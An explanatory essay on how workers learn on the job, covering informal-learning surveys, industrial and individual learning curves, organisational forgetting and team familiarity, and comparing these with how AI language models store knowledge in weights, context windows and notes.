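# How human workers learn on the job and what that implies for AI learning

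## What it means to learn a job, and how AI systems hold knowledge

Learning on the job is lasting improvement at a job that comes from doing it, rather than from training beforehand. A new employee is usually more useful after six months than on the first day. By contrast, AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude normally begin each session with the same internal settings as the last, whatever happened in between.

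People disagree about how much this matters for forecasts of AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued, in explaining what AI systems lack, that experience accounts for much of what makes an employee useful. If so, a model that passes every entrance test could still be disappointing to work with over the long term. But the difference may hold AI systems back very little if they can store experience in some other way, or start with enough skill to do without it.

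### What a worker picks up

Suppose a clerk joins a wholesaler to send out invoices. Over the first few months, the clerk gets faster with the accounting software and better at spotting wrong figures. These are general skills that another employer would pay for. The clerk also learns that one customer, a restaurant chain called Marlow, returns any invoice emailed without an order number in the subject line. This kind of knowledge is specific to a firm or client and loses nearly all its value when the clerk leaves. Meanwhile, the manager at Marlow gets to know the clerk, answers the clerk's calls, and doesn't complain when an invoice goes out late.

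Marlow's goodwill makes the clerk more valuable, but it is a change in the manager there, not something the clerk has learned. A replacement who knew everything the clerk knows would still have to earn it. Wages and an employer's sense of a worker's value tend to mix this sort of trust with skill and knowledge, which is a reason to be careful about using either to measure learning.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, draws a similar distinction between job-specific and transferable skills in *Benefits, participation, drivers, and policy approaches*, its review of research on learning outside courses. Much job-specific knowledge is also tacit, meaning that a person uses it but cannot fully put it into words. The OECD's examples include internal politics, communication styles and other "unwritten rules" of a workplace, which people rarely learn from formal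 training. General skill is partly tacit too. For example, an experienced clerk may sense that a total is wrong before finding the error.

The gains can be large. The 2024 edition of Andries de Grip's *The importance of informal learning at work*, published by IZA World of Labor, cites a study in which car windshield installers performed 82% better after a year than when they started. New agents in a call centre improved by 64% within their first year. Installers and agents deal mostly with strangers, so these gains seem to reflect learning rather than growing trust. The figures do not separate general skill from knowledge of the particular firm. Both jobs also consist of short, repeated tasks where improvement is easy to count, so it would be a mistake to apply the percentages to lawyers or engineers.

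### Where the learning comes from

Workers improve partly by repeating the same task. They also get feedback on how well their work turned out, either from the work itself (Marlow returns the invoice) or from another person. Some do deliberate practice, which a teacher usually designs to fix a specific weakness, with immediate feedback and many repetitions. Workers also learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions. Several of these often happen at once, as when a colleague explains why the invoice came back.

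Researchers call most of this informal learning, to distinguish it from courses and other organised training. Surveys leave little doubt that workers spend more time on it than on training. In a Dutch survey that de Grip reports in IZA World of Labor, workers spent 22% of their working hours in 2020 on activities from which they learned something, down from 31% in 2004. Informal activities made up 91% of that learning time, or roughly ten hours for every hour of training. Workers said they learned about as much from an hour of informal learning as from an hour of training.

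Evidence from the rest of Europe supports this. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, surveyed 44,752 employees in 29 countries between October 2023 and February 2024. Cedefop's *Beyond skills development* (2026) reports that about half of workers had received no training from their employer in the past year, apart from induction, health and safety sessions and training on workplace conduct, much of which employers have to provide. Far fewer said they never learned on their own initiative, for example through the work itself, by trying out new methods or by asking a more experienced colleague. On average, workers took part in employer-organised activities about two thirds as often as in self-initiated ones. That ratio comes from a five-point scale from "never" to "very often", so it can't be converted into hours.

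The Cedefop researchers also looked at which activities go together. Watching colleagues and asking for advice formed one cluster, and trial and error, reflection and learning while working formed another close to it. Courses were separate from both. The questionnaire's ten activities did not include deliberate practice, so the survey cannot show how common it is.

In the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, 58% of adults reported that their job involves learning by doing at least once a week, and 51% reported learning new things at work at least once a week. The share who reported learning new things weekly ranges from 22% in Poland to 72% in Switzerland. Some of that variation is probably due to how firms organise work, and some to how people understand the question.

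*Learning on the Job* (Liu, 2020), which urges AI researchers to build systems that learn while in use, repeats a widely circulated claim that people acquire about 70% of their knowledge while working, 20% by imitating others and 10% through formal training. It gives no source for the split. According to the University of Twente's *Rethinking the 70-20-10 Rule*, the numbers come from research on how executives develop leadership skills, and the original researchers offered them as a rough indication. One of them, Morgan McCall, later called the rule "folklore". In one of the few studies to test it, 84 executives at a single company credited only 16% of their learning to experience and 44% to other people. *70-20-10 and the Dominance of Informal Learning* (Clardy, 2018) examined five bodies of literature that all seem to arrive at 70% or more for informal learning, found the evidence behind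 them weak, and recommended setting the rule aside. The Dutch figure of 91% doesn't support the rule, because it measures the share of learning time and not how much of people's skill came from each source.

All of these surveys rely on what workers report, and nobody tested the workers before and after. Cedefop, for example, measures skill by asking people how much better they have become at their job over the past year. Their answers correlate fairly strongly (0.58) with how often they say they engage in learning, but a person inclined to give generous answers would give them to both questions. Cedefop describes its results as associations, and it had no room in the interview to ask how long each activity lasted or how good it was.

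Survey wording also affects how much learning people report. In the Adult Education Survey run by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which covers learning in and outside work, the manual has interviewers ask whether people "deliberately" tried to learn something on a particular topic. The OECD's *Enhancing the measurement of informal learning* compares two Dutch-language versions from 2022. The Flemish version kept that wording, while the version used in the Netherlands dropped it. Reported participation was 9 percentage points above the EU average in the Netherlands and 20 points below it in Belgium. The wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Flanders is only part of Belgium, but it is hard to know how much of the gap reflects a real difference in learning.

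On this evidence, workers clearly spend more time learning informally than in training. The evidence that informal learning produces more skill than training is much weaker. De Grip believes that it does, but says its causal effect on performance is still unclear.

### How a language model holds knowledge

Suppose the wholesaler now hands the invoices to an AI model. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its lasting knowledge is stored in its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. In the first phase of training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, explains that a model's store of facts is a side effect of this process.

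Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reinforcement learning alongside pre-training (the text-prediction phase) as a source of that model's abilities. Reinforcement learning is the closest a model comes to a worker's practice with feedback, but it normally happens before release and on tasks the developer chose.

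After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. OpenAI's developer specification page for *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, more than four months before the model's public release. A model like this would already have considerable general skill when the wholesaler started using it, including in bookkeeping. If its reinforcement learning included invoicing tasks, it might even have the habit of checking what each customer requires. But it would have no information about Marlow's subject lines, because its training text didn't include any.

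The model therefore has to get the fact from its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Developers measure the window's size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. If someone at the wholesaler types Marlow's rule into the session on Tuesday morning, the model can apply it to every invoice that day.

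If an employee pastes in five invoices that Marlow accepted and five that it returned, the model may well work out the rule without being told. This is called in-context learning. The model improves within a session because of what is in its context window, and its weights don't change. In-context learning can be powerful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to find its way through unfamiliar interactive environments, and that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But when Tuesday's session closes, the contents of its context window are lost. A new session on Thursday starts from the same weights, and without some further arrangement the model will send Marlow an invoice that gets returned.

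The fact can be lost even within one session. When a long session nearly fills the window, the software replaces the session so far with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic says the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise everything up to that point, and then continues from the summary with the held-back message added. A good summary would keep Marlow's rule, but a poor one might reduce it to a remark that some customers have special requirements, which would not help with the next invoice. OpenAI acknowledges that in programming, each compaction can drop details such as why an earlier fix failed. Its coding tool Codex now lets Astra keep separate notes and search the earlier windows.

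Notes can also carry a fact from one session to the next. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. On Thursday, the software inserts the note into a fresh context window before the user's first message. Marlow's rule would persist the same way, in a file outside the model that the model rereads each session. This works well for a rule that fits in a sentence. It should work less well for tacit knowledge, because a note holds only what a person or the model has managed to put into words.

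The last place to store the fact is in the model's weights. The wholesaler, or the model's developer, could train the model further on the firm's own records. If the training succeeded, Marlow's rule would be available in every later session without loading a note or taking up space in the window. Companies do not do this after every working day, partly because a single set of weights usually serves many customers, and the wholesaler would not want its clients' habits in a model that its competitors use. There is also a technical obstacle. A clerk who learns Marlow's rule does not get worse at arithmetic, but neural networks are prone to what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Liu explains that when a network learns a series of tasks, training on each new one tends to change the weights that earlier tasks depend on, which makes the network worse at those earlier tasks.

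Research on this obstacle is called continual learning, a term writers use in two senses. In the narrow sense, which Liu and much of the technical literature use, it means changes to the model itself. Liu defines on-the-job learning for AI more strictly, requiring the system to discover new tasks by itself, gather its own training data, and learn from them step by step without interrupting its work. One example is a hotel robot that notices an unfamiliar guest, asks for a name, takes some pictures and greets the guest by name the next time. In the broad sense, continual learning is any improvement that an AI system draws from successive experience after its release, wherever it stores that experience. The note about Marlow counts only in the broad sense. That sense is better for comparing AI systems with employees, because the wholesaler mainly needs Thursday's invoice to go out with the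 order number in the subject line, whether or not the model itself has changed.

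## Learning curves: how fast performance improves with repetition

A learning curve relates accumulated experience (units built, hours practised) to performance (hours of work per unit, error rate). It would show whether an 82% gain in a year, like that of the windshield installers, came mostly in the first month or built up evenly over all twelve. For both factories and individuals, gains are usually large at first and then get smaller. Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the curve for individuals and about how much of the improvement in factories comes from learning.

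### Wright's aircraft and the 80% curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs showing that aeroplanes became cheaper as a factory built more of them. Mishina (1999), in *Learning by New Experiences*, explains that the graphs became straight lines when both axes were logarithmic. After years of collecting data, Wright had figures for fewer than 150 aeroplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. But the same pattern has since fitted data from shipbuilding, machine tools, speciality chemicals and semiconductors quite well.

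A straight line on logarithmic scales corresponds to a power function:

y(n) = a · n^(−b)

Here n is a unit's place in the production sequence, y(n) is the labour needed to make that unit, a is the labour for the first unit, and b sets how fast the labour falls. Doubling n multiplies y by 2^(−b), however large n is. This constant is the progress ratio, the share of the earlier cost or time that remains after cumulative output doubles.

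Suppose the first unit takes 100 hours and the progress ratio is 80%. The second unit then takes 80 hours, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.2. Solving 2^(−b) = 0.8 gives b ≈ 0.32, and using that value in the formula gives about 70 hours for the third unit. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* calls this both the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" and the "Minus One-third Curve". The names are nearly equivalent, since b = 1/3 gives a progress ratio of 79.4%.

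Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the hours per unit by the same percentage, but at a steady production rate each doubling takes longer than the last. On an 80% curve, halving the hours takes about 8.6 times as much cumulative output. A plant that builds one unit a week would get from 100 hours per unit to about 51 in eight weeks, and to about 26 after 69 weeks. Reaching 13 hours would take about 11 years. A mature plant can therefore look as if it has stopped improving even though its progress ratio has not changed.

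A progress ratio of 80% is also ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it applies to the average of all units so far or to each unit separately. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a review of the decade after 1956, Wright's hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the first two then average 80 hours, so the second takes 60. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) note that defence cost analysts took up both Wright's method and one that Crawford published in 1947, which applies the formula to each unit separately. Under Crawford's method, the second unit takes 80 hours.

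Mishina studied the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. The five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. Mishina fits a classical learning curve to the monthly data and gets an exponent b of 0.472, so hours fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output, a progress ratio of about 72%. The price per aircraft fell much less, by about 40% from the first mass-produced bomber to the last, because materials dominated the total cost and Boeing had also improved the plane.

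When Boeing cut back B-17 production, the hours per aircraft rose again, to 21,357 in December 1944. The learning-curve formula cannot account for this rise, because it has hours falling as cumulative output grows, and cumulative output never shrinks. One possible explanation for such reversals is organisational forgetting, the loss of earlier gains through turnover or interruption.

### How much the rate varies

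The 80% curve is typical, but progress ratios vary widely. In 1984 John Dutton and Annie Thomas collected 108 progress ratios from 22 field studies. The most common values were 81% and 82%, but the range ran from 55% to 107%. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the eighth takes about 17 hours at the low end of that range and about 123 at the high end, where hours per unit rise with experience.

Argote and Epple (1990) focus on this variation in *Learning Curves in Manufacturing*. They report that some organisations make remarkable gains while others show little or no learning. Their reasons include forgetting, employee turnover, knowledge transferred from other products or firms, and economies of scale, only some of which concern how well people learn from repetition. A forecaster who assumes 80% for a new plant is therefore using a rough average, and repetition alone does not guarantee improvement.

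### Do individuals follow the same curve?

Factory curves combine the work of thousands of people with changes in tools and organisation. In 1959 the psychologist Edward Crossman published figures closer to individual skill, covering operators of cigar-making machines, some new and some who had already made millions of cigars. Operators seemed to get faster for about two years, or some three million cigars, and then levelled off near the machine's minimum time.

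Each point on Crossman's graph is one operator's average over a week, so the curve compares different people at different stages. If slow operators tended to quit, the veterans would have been faster than the novices even if no one had learned anything. This probably doesn't explain the whole slope, but it is a reason not to treat the graph as one worker's history.

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom gathered practice data from many tasks, most of them in the laboratory, and argued that a power function described them all. Psychologists came to call this the power law of practice. To explain it, Newell and Rosenbloom proposed that people learn with practice to treat familiar patterns as single units, or chunks. Learning small patterns helps right away because they come up constantly, but larger patterns come up less often, so each new one helps more rarely and progress slows.

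The main rival is an exponential function:

y(n) = c + d · e^(−rn)

Here c is the fastest time the learner will ever reach, d is the avoidable time at the start, and r is the learning rate. Each repetition removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable time. With a power function, that fraction is inversely proportional to n. If b is 0.32, each repetition removes about 3.2% of the time around the tenth attempt and only about 0.32% around the hundredth.

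In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted power and exponential functions to 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential function fitted better in every data set that kept the individual series separate. Averaging the series shifted the result towards the power function, so they concluded that the power law was largely a product of averaging.

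Three invented clerks show how this happens. Each starts with 100 seconds of avoidable time per invoice, and that time falls along a perfect exponential curve. Ana's halves every day, Ben's every 10 days and Chloe's every 100 days. The table gives the avoidable seconds remaining.

| Days of practice | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Average as a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 93 | 99 | 81 | – |
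| 2 | 25 | 87 | 99 | 70 | 87% |
| 4 | 6 | 76 | 97 | 60 | 85% |
| 8 | 0 | 57 | 95 | 51 | 85% |
| 16 | 0 | 33 | 90 | 41 | 80% |
| 32 | 0 | 11 | 80 | 30 | 74% |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 64 | 22 | 72% |

Practice doubles from each row to the next, so a true power curve would have the same percentage throughout the last column. The average comes fairly close, falling from 87% to 72%, while Ben's own percentages, calculated the same way, fall from 93% to 11%. Most of the fall in the average in the first few days is Ana's. By day 16 she has nothing left to gain, and after day 32 nearly all the remaining improvement is Chloe's. The average's learning rate slows because the fast learners finish first, even though none of the three clerks' own rates does.

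A manager who predicted Ben's progress from a power curve fitted to the team's average would expect him to keep improving for years, but he is within a second or so of his limit by day 64. Curves for AI systems, such as those from the EdgeBench benchmark, can mislead in the same way when they pool many tasks or runs.

A fitted curve can also mislead if it leaves out the minimum time a task can take. Anderson (1999) describes an earlier criticism by Heathcote and Mewhort that most attempts to fit power functions ignored this minimum, and that exponentials might fit better with it included. Crossman's operators had such a minimum, set by the machine's cycle time.

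One person's progress may not follow a simple exponential either. Karl Newell, Mayer-Kress and Liu suggest in *Human learning* that it may combine several exponential processes on different timescales. For instance, a worker might warm up within minutes but build a lasting skill over weeks. Added together, such processes can look like a power function in a single learner, for the same reason that the group curve for Ana, Ben and Chloe does.

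Under both functions, improvement also slows from the first attempt. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues point out that there are sometimes clear exceptions. When they compared a wider set of functions, a delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the experimental tasks. In this function, improvement starts slowly, speeds up, and later tapers off. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort were among the researchers, so the result is a revision of their earlier view, not an independent test of it. The evidence against a power law for individuals seems strong, but the case for any single replacement is weaker.

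### Plateaus and sudden jumps

Real people's records are often less smooth than any of these functions. In the 1890s, William Bryan and Noble Harter followed students learning to receive Morse code and described weeks of almost no progress, after which speed climbed again. They thought the students had been decoding letter by letter and were only gradually learning to hear whole words. Psychologists argued for decades over whether these plateaus were real, and later researchers often failed to find them.

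*Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (Gray and Lindstedt, 2017) returns to the question using individual records. According to a National Academies profile of Gray, a person makes no progress during a plateau. A dip sometimes means the person is discovering or inventing a new method, and a leap follows once they are using it, taking performance above what gradual learning would predict. For example, a clerk who switches from the mouse to keyboard shortcuts might work more slowly in the first week and faster than ever in the second.

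Gray and Lindstedt reanalysed two classic studies of individual performance and found plateaus and dips that led to leaps. They analysed a third using changepoint analysis, a statistical method for finding when a series shifts. Destefano and Gray found similar irregularity in nine people playing Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists use to study skill. The average curve did not represent any individual player's progress.

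These studies show that leaps happen, but not how common they are at work. A dip can also come from tiredness or stress, as Destefano and Gray acknowledge, and a random run of bad days is easy to mistake for the dip before a leap. Still, an employer who judges a worker by the trend of recent months might give up on that worker in the middle of a dip, or credit a leap to extra effort when the cause was a better method.

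### Does experience cause the improvement?

A learning curve can reflect causes other than workers getting better at their jobs. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve. Wright listed workers' growing proficiency among the causes, but he also included fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more aircraft, and tooling that let the factory use less skilled labour. Mishina observes that these causes match almost exactly the ones Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of a pin factory, in his discussion of the division of labour.

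Set-up time alone can produce a steep learning curve if you plot cumulative averages, as Wright did. Suppose a factory spends 90 hours preparing its fixtures and then 10 hours on every unit, with no improvement. The average time per unit still falls from 100 hours after one unit to 55 after two, 32.5 after four and about 21 after eight.

Cost reductions that come with time can also look like learning. Suppose better materials and machine tools cut a product's cost by 7% a year, whatever its makers do, and cumulative output doubles every three years. With each doubling, the cost falls to 0.93³, or about 80%, of its earlier level. This matches a textbook 80% curve, although nobody in the factory has learned anything. More generally, if costs fall exponentially at rate g and cumulative output grows exponentially at rate h, the data will follow a power function with b = g/h.

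Causation can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, gives the example of solar panels, whose cost has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the number installed. Part of this relationship may come from learning through production, and part from lower prices leading people to install more panels.

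War production avoids part of this problem because armies order bombers when they need them, not when bombers become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used Second World War data to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and they attribute about half of the fall in costs to each. Policymakers who relied on the raw curve would then expect roughly twice the savings that extra production would deliver.

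Scale is harder to separate out. When a plant is building up production, its monthly output and cumulative output rise together, and Mishina warns that it may be impossible to tell their effects apart with statistics alone. In his regressions, cumulative output by itself gives the b of 0.472. Adding monthly output and one other variable lowers b to 0.291, and adding a further variable lowers it to 0.052, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number of bombers already built may therefore be a poor explanation for Boeing's enormous gain in productivity.

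The Liberty ships were long a favourite example of learning by doing. American yards built more than 2,700 of these cargo ships to a standard design during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each one fell steeply. Earlier economists credited the gains to experience because they treated the yards' equipment as roughly fixed. In a 2001 re-analysis, Peter Thompson used new data on investment and found that the yards had kept adding capital as they built, which explained much of the gain. Part of the remainder reflected lower quality, since some hulls cracked. Thompson's estimates are still consistent with some learning, but much less than the original curves suggested.

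### What the curve leaves out

Even after all these corrections, some of the improvement probably comes from experience. A learning curve shows how fast performance improves, but not how experience produces the improvement. Lapré explains in *Inside the Learning Curve* that the curve got its name because researchers attributed the fall in cost to organisational learning. Some researchers have since extended the formula to account for forgetting and for learning from other organisations. These additions can improve the fit without identifying who learned what.

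In their economic model, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) leave open who is learning. They treat skill as knowledge. Someone makes a decision in each period, and repetition leaves that person better informed, so the decisions improve and produce a learning curve. That person could be the worker, the manager, the engineer or the head of purchasing. To find out which of them learned, researchers need more detailed records, such as those a later study obtained from a car plant.

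Suppose customers return ten of the wholesaler's invoices a week in January and two a week in June. The clerk may have worked out each customer's rules from the returned invoices, or a colleague may have explained them. Or the manager may have changed the software so that nobody can send an invoice without an order number. The curve from January to June could look the same in all three cases, but if the clerk resigns in July, returns may go back up in the first two and probably not in the third.

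## Whether the learning sits in workers, teams or the organisation

When someone resigns, the firm's loss depends on whether the knowledge was in that person's memory, in how they worked with colleagues, or in the firm's tools and procedures. Researchers can't observe directly where knowledge sits, so they study occasions when people and workplaces separate, such as when a new crew takes over a production line, a surgeon operates at a different hospital, or a factory cuts its output.

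### A second shift at a car plant

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) used a major car maker's records from one assembly plant. The records covered a production year and hundreds of separate processes along the line, so the economists could see which step had caused a defect. Most older studies of aircraft and ships had only one figure for the whole factory.

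Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks and more slowly after that. The plant started with one shift and added another some weeks later. From the beginning, the new crew's defect rate was close to the rate the first crew had reached by then. If the improvement had been in the first crew's skills, the new crew should have started with many defects and improved along the same curve.

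The two crews shared the line, the tools, the parts and the written instructions. Suppose a worker in the first week notices that a door seal keeps wrinkling. The plant logs the defect against that step, and an engineer changes the fixture that holds the door. From then on the seal goes in flat, whoever is working there. Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. This is consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

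Two other patterns in the records support this. The same steps tended to cause defects on both shifts, which would be unlikely if defects depended mainly on who was doing the job. And defect rates were only slightly higher on days with many absences.

The new crew may have had help that the comparison misses. Some of its members had probably built cars before, and the first crew could have passed on advice in person. The plant's systems also existed to reduce defects, so other kinds of skill might have transferred more slowly. Still, advice alone seems unlikely to have replaced eight weeks of practice at hundreds of different steps. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer*, had earlier studied the same question at another manufacturing plant that added a shift, and found that much of the knowledge carried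 over quickly there as well.

Experienced workers still matter. Someone had to notice the wrinkled seal, and a plant that replaced its whole workforce would keep its old fixes but might be worse at finding new ones.

### Surgeons at more than one hospital

Heart surgeons in the United States often work as independent contractors at several hospitals, so the same surgeon can be compared in different workplaces at about the same time. Huckman and Pisano (2006) made this comparison in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, using records of 38,577 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. They measured performance by how many patients died, adjusted for how ill the patients were beforehand.

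A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but operations elsewhere brought no significant improvement. For example, a surgeon who did forty bypasses in a quarter at one hospital and five at another seemed to benefit from the forty only at the first. This suggests that practice does not improve only the surgeon, since the benefit would then carry over equally to other hospitals.

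This result concerns recent practice, and surgeons keep their years of training when they work at another hospital. "No significant improvement" could also mean a small improvement that the data could not detect. Still, the finding counts against the view that surgical skill belongs entirely to the individual. Huckman and Pisano offer preliminary evidence that the difference comes from familiarity with what a particular hospital provides, which could include its staff, equipment and routines.

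### Separating the person from the team

A nurse may have assisted at 50 knee replacements, 12 of them with today's surgeon, in a hospital that has done 600. In *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together*, Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005) measured these three kinds of experience at a teaching hospital and examined how each related to the time a hip or knee replacement took. They expected individual experience to make people more proficient, experience working together to improve coordination, and the hospital's experience to let people draw on what others had learned.

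Every operation adds to the experience of the workers, the team and the hospital at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Reagans and colleagues estimated the effect of each kind of experience while holding the other two constant, and found that each contributed separately to the team's performance. If a hospital replaced a nurse with an equally experienced one, the team would therefore perform less well, because the new nurse and the surgeon would not have worked together before. The study measured performance by speed, however, so the findings may not hold for the quality of the operations.

 

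*Assessment of Team Dynamics and Operative Efficiency in Hip and Knee Arthroplasty* covers all 641 first-time hip and knee replacements in one year at Stanford Health Care in California. According to OR Manager's summary (2023), knee replacements were 26.5 minutes shorter when the surgeon's preferred anaesthetist was present. When one circulating nurse replaced another during the operation, the patient spent 19.6 minutes longer in the room for a hip replacement and 14 minutes longer for a knee replacement.

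These differences are large, but cause and effect are hard to separate. A change of nurse may delay an operation, and a long operation is more likely to run past the end of a nurse's shift. Surgeons may also prefer certain anaesthetists because those anaesthetists are fast with everyone. Hip replacements took 26.3 minutes longer when the surgeon's preferred equipment vendor attended. Familiarity is unlikely to slow a team down that much, so surgeons may be asking for that vendor on difficult cases, although the researchers adjusted for complexity.

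Results from other hospitals are less consistent. *The Impact of Surgical Team Familiarity on Length of Procedure*, by Parker, Lei and colleagues, found that the relationship between familiarity and procedure length varied with the procedure, the team member and the site. One reason may be that some pairs matter more than others. The University of Iowa's Tippie College of Business (2021) describes research on 7,070 surgeries which found that the experience that counts is with the core member of the team, in this case the surgeon. Averaging over every pair in the room would dilute that effect.

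Teams also differ in how fast they learn together. In an interview with Cath Lab Digest (2002), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School discussed 16 cardiac surgery teams that had all adopted the same minimally invasive procedure. Teams that treated it as a joint project learned faster than teams whose surgeon saw the other members as interchangeable assistants.

The pattern also appears outside hospitals. strategy+business' *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams* describes research by Robert Huckman, Bradley Staats and David Upton on 1,015 software projects at Wipro, an Indian technology company. Teams did better when their members had worked together before and when people had experience in the role they were filling. Years at the company predicted performance much less reliably.

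### What passes between pizza stores

Knowledge that an organisation holds may not reach all of its branches. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) studied weekly data from 36 pizza stores in south-western Pennsylvania over a year and a half. The stores were all franchises of the same corporation but belonged to 10 owners.

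In a study of 36 pizza stores, the cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience and as other stores with the same owner gained experience. The experience of stores with different owners made no detectable difference. The recipe can't explain this, because every store sold the same corporation's pizza. Stores with the same owner have more chances to share managers, meet and talk by phone. If all 36 stores had pooled what they learned, as copies of an AI model might, each could have drawn on several times as much experience.

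Some discoveries did cross between owners. Linda Argote and Eric Darr later described a store where the pepperoni on deep-dish pizzas slid into a clump as the cheese melted. Someone there found that arranging the slices like the spokes of a wheel kept them evenly spread, and the method eventually reached stores throughout the corporation. It was easy to show and copy, and anyone could see that it worked. A manager's feel for how much dough to prepare on a rainy Friday is hard to show, copy or check.

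Kalnins and Mayer (2004) make a similar distinction in *Franchising, ownership, and experience*, a study of which pizza restaurants survive. They argue that an owner's experience produces tacit knowledge that is useful mainly nearby, whereas a franchisor (the company that licenses the brand) usually writes its lessons down, so those lessons should also help distant restaurants.

### How organisations forget

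Darr and colleagues also found that the stores' knowledge depreciated quickly. On their estimates, roughly half of it would be gone after a month without production. To measure organisational forgetting of this kind, researchers replace cumulative output in the learning curve with a stock of experience that can shrink:

K(t) = λ · K(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock at the end of a period, q(t) is the output during that period, and λ is the share of the stock that survives from one period to the next. If λ is 1, nothing is lost and K is cumulative output. If λ is 0.96 and the period is a month, 4% of the stock disappears every month.

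In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied production of the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, then rose after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard's estimate implies that Lockheed kept only about 61% of its experience from one year to the next. Experience with one version of the aircraft also carried over only partly to a later version.

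Suppose a factory has built ten machines a month for many years, with λ at 0.96, and each machine now takes 100 hours. Its stock has settled at 250, because the 4% forgotten each month is ten, the same as the month's output adds. The workers are still learning, but the factory has stopped improving because forgetting cancels the gain.

A strike then closes the factory for six months, and the stock falls to 250 × 0.96⁶, or about 196. On an 80% learning curve, the first machine after the strike takes about 108 hours. If the factory closed for a full year, it would take about 117. At ten machines a month, the shortfall shrinks by only 4% a month, so the factory would need about 17 months to regain half the stock it lost during the strike.

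A permanent cut in output eventually does more damage than a short stoppage. If the factory drops to five machines a month and stays there, the stock gradually falls to 125, half its old level. On an 80% curve, that raises the hours per machine to 125.

Manufacturers usually justify selling early units at a loss by arguing that the experience gained will make later units cheaper to build. Lockheed sold the L-1011 for less than the cost of building another one through essentially all of its 14-year production run, and lost about $2.5 billion. If experience fades, a firm also has to keep output up to retain what it learned from the early units.

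The formula can also produce a rise in hours like Boeing's in late 1944, but Lockheed's rate of forgetting is too low to explain the size of that rise. Boeing's hours per B-17 rose by 39% in four months. With Boeing's own learning curve and Lockheed's rate of forgetting, even a complete halt in production for four months would have raised them by only about 8%. To reach 39%, Boeing would have had to lose about half its stock of experience in that time.

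There was probably another cause. If a firm cuts output faster than its workforce, the hours per aircraft rise even if nobody has forgotten anything. The same problem affects other estimates of forgetting, since production usually slows for reasons that also make a factory less efficient. Peter Thompson studied the Liberty ships again in 2007 and found much slower forgetting than an earlier analysis had. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but any particular value of λ deserves caution.

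The value of λ also does not show what the organisation lost. Experienced people may have left, those who stayed may be out of practice, or workers may have stopped following a useful procedure. These problems need different remedies. Rehiring former workers would help with the first, and a few days of practice might be enough for the second.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in the work they examined. On an assembly line, engineers have divided the job into small steps, and most defects arise in a single step. A fix can go into a tool or an instruction, so the next worker benefits. In an operating theatre, part of the skill is anticipating what a particular person will need. A hospital can list the instruments for a knee replacement, but it is much harder to write down what a particular surgeon will want when the bleeding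 is heavier than expected.

But standardisation alone does not preserve what people learn. Making franchise pizza is highly standardised, and Lockheed's workers had engineering drawings to follow, yet both the pizza stores and Lockheed appear to have lost experience quickly. The car plant also had a system that traced defects to a particular step, and people whose job was to remove the cause. In a pizza store with high staff turnover and nobody to record what worked, workers could easily have to learn the same lesson several times.

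Most jobs involve some of each kind of knowledge. The wholesaler's software can handle Marlow's order number, but it can't replace the clerk's sense of which late payers need a phone call and which will pay if left alone. A new clerk might pick up some of that from a colleague but will have to learn much of it by dealing with the customers.

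## How long it takes to become proficient in different jobs

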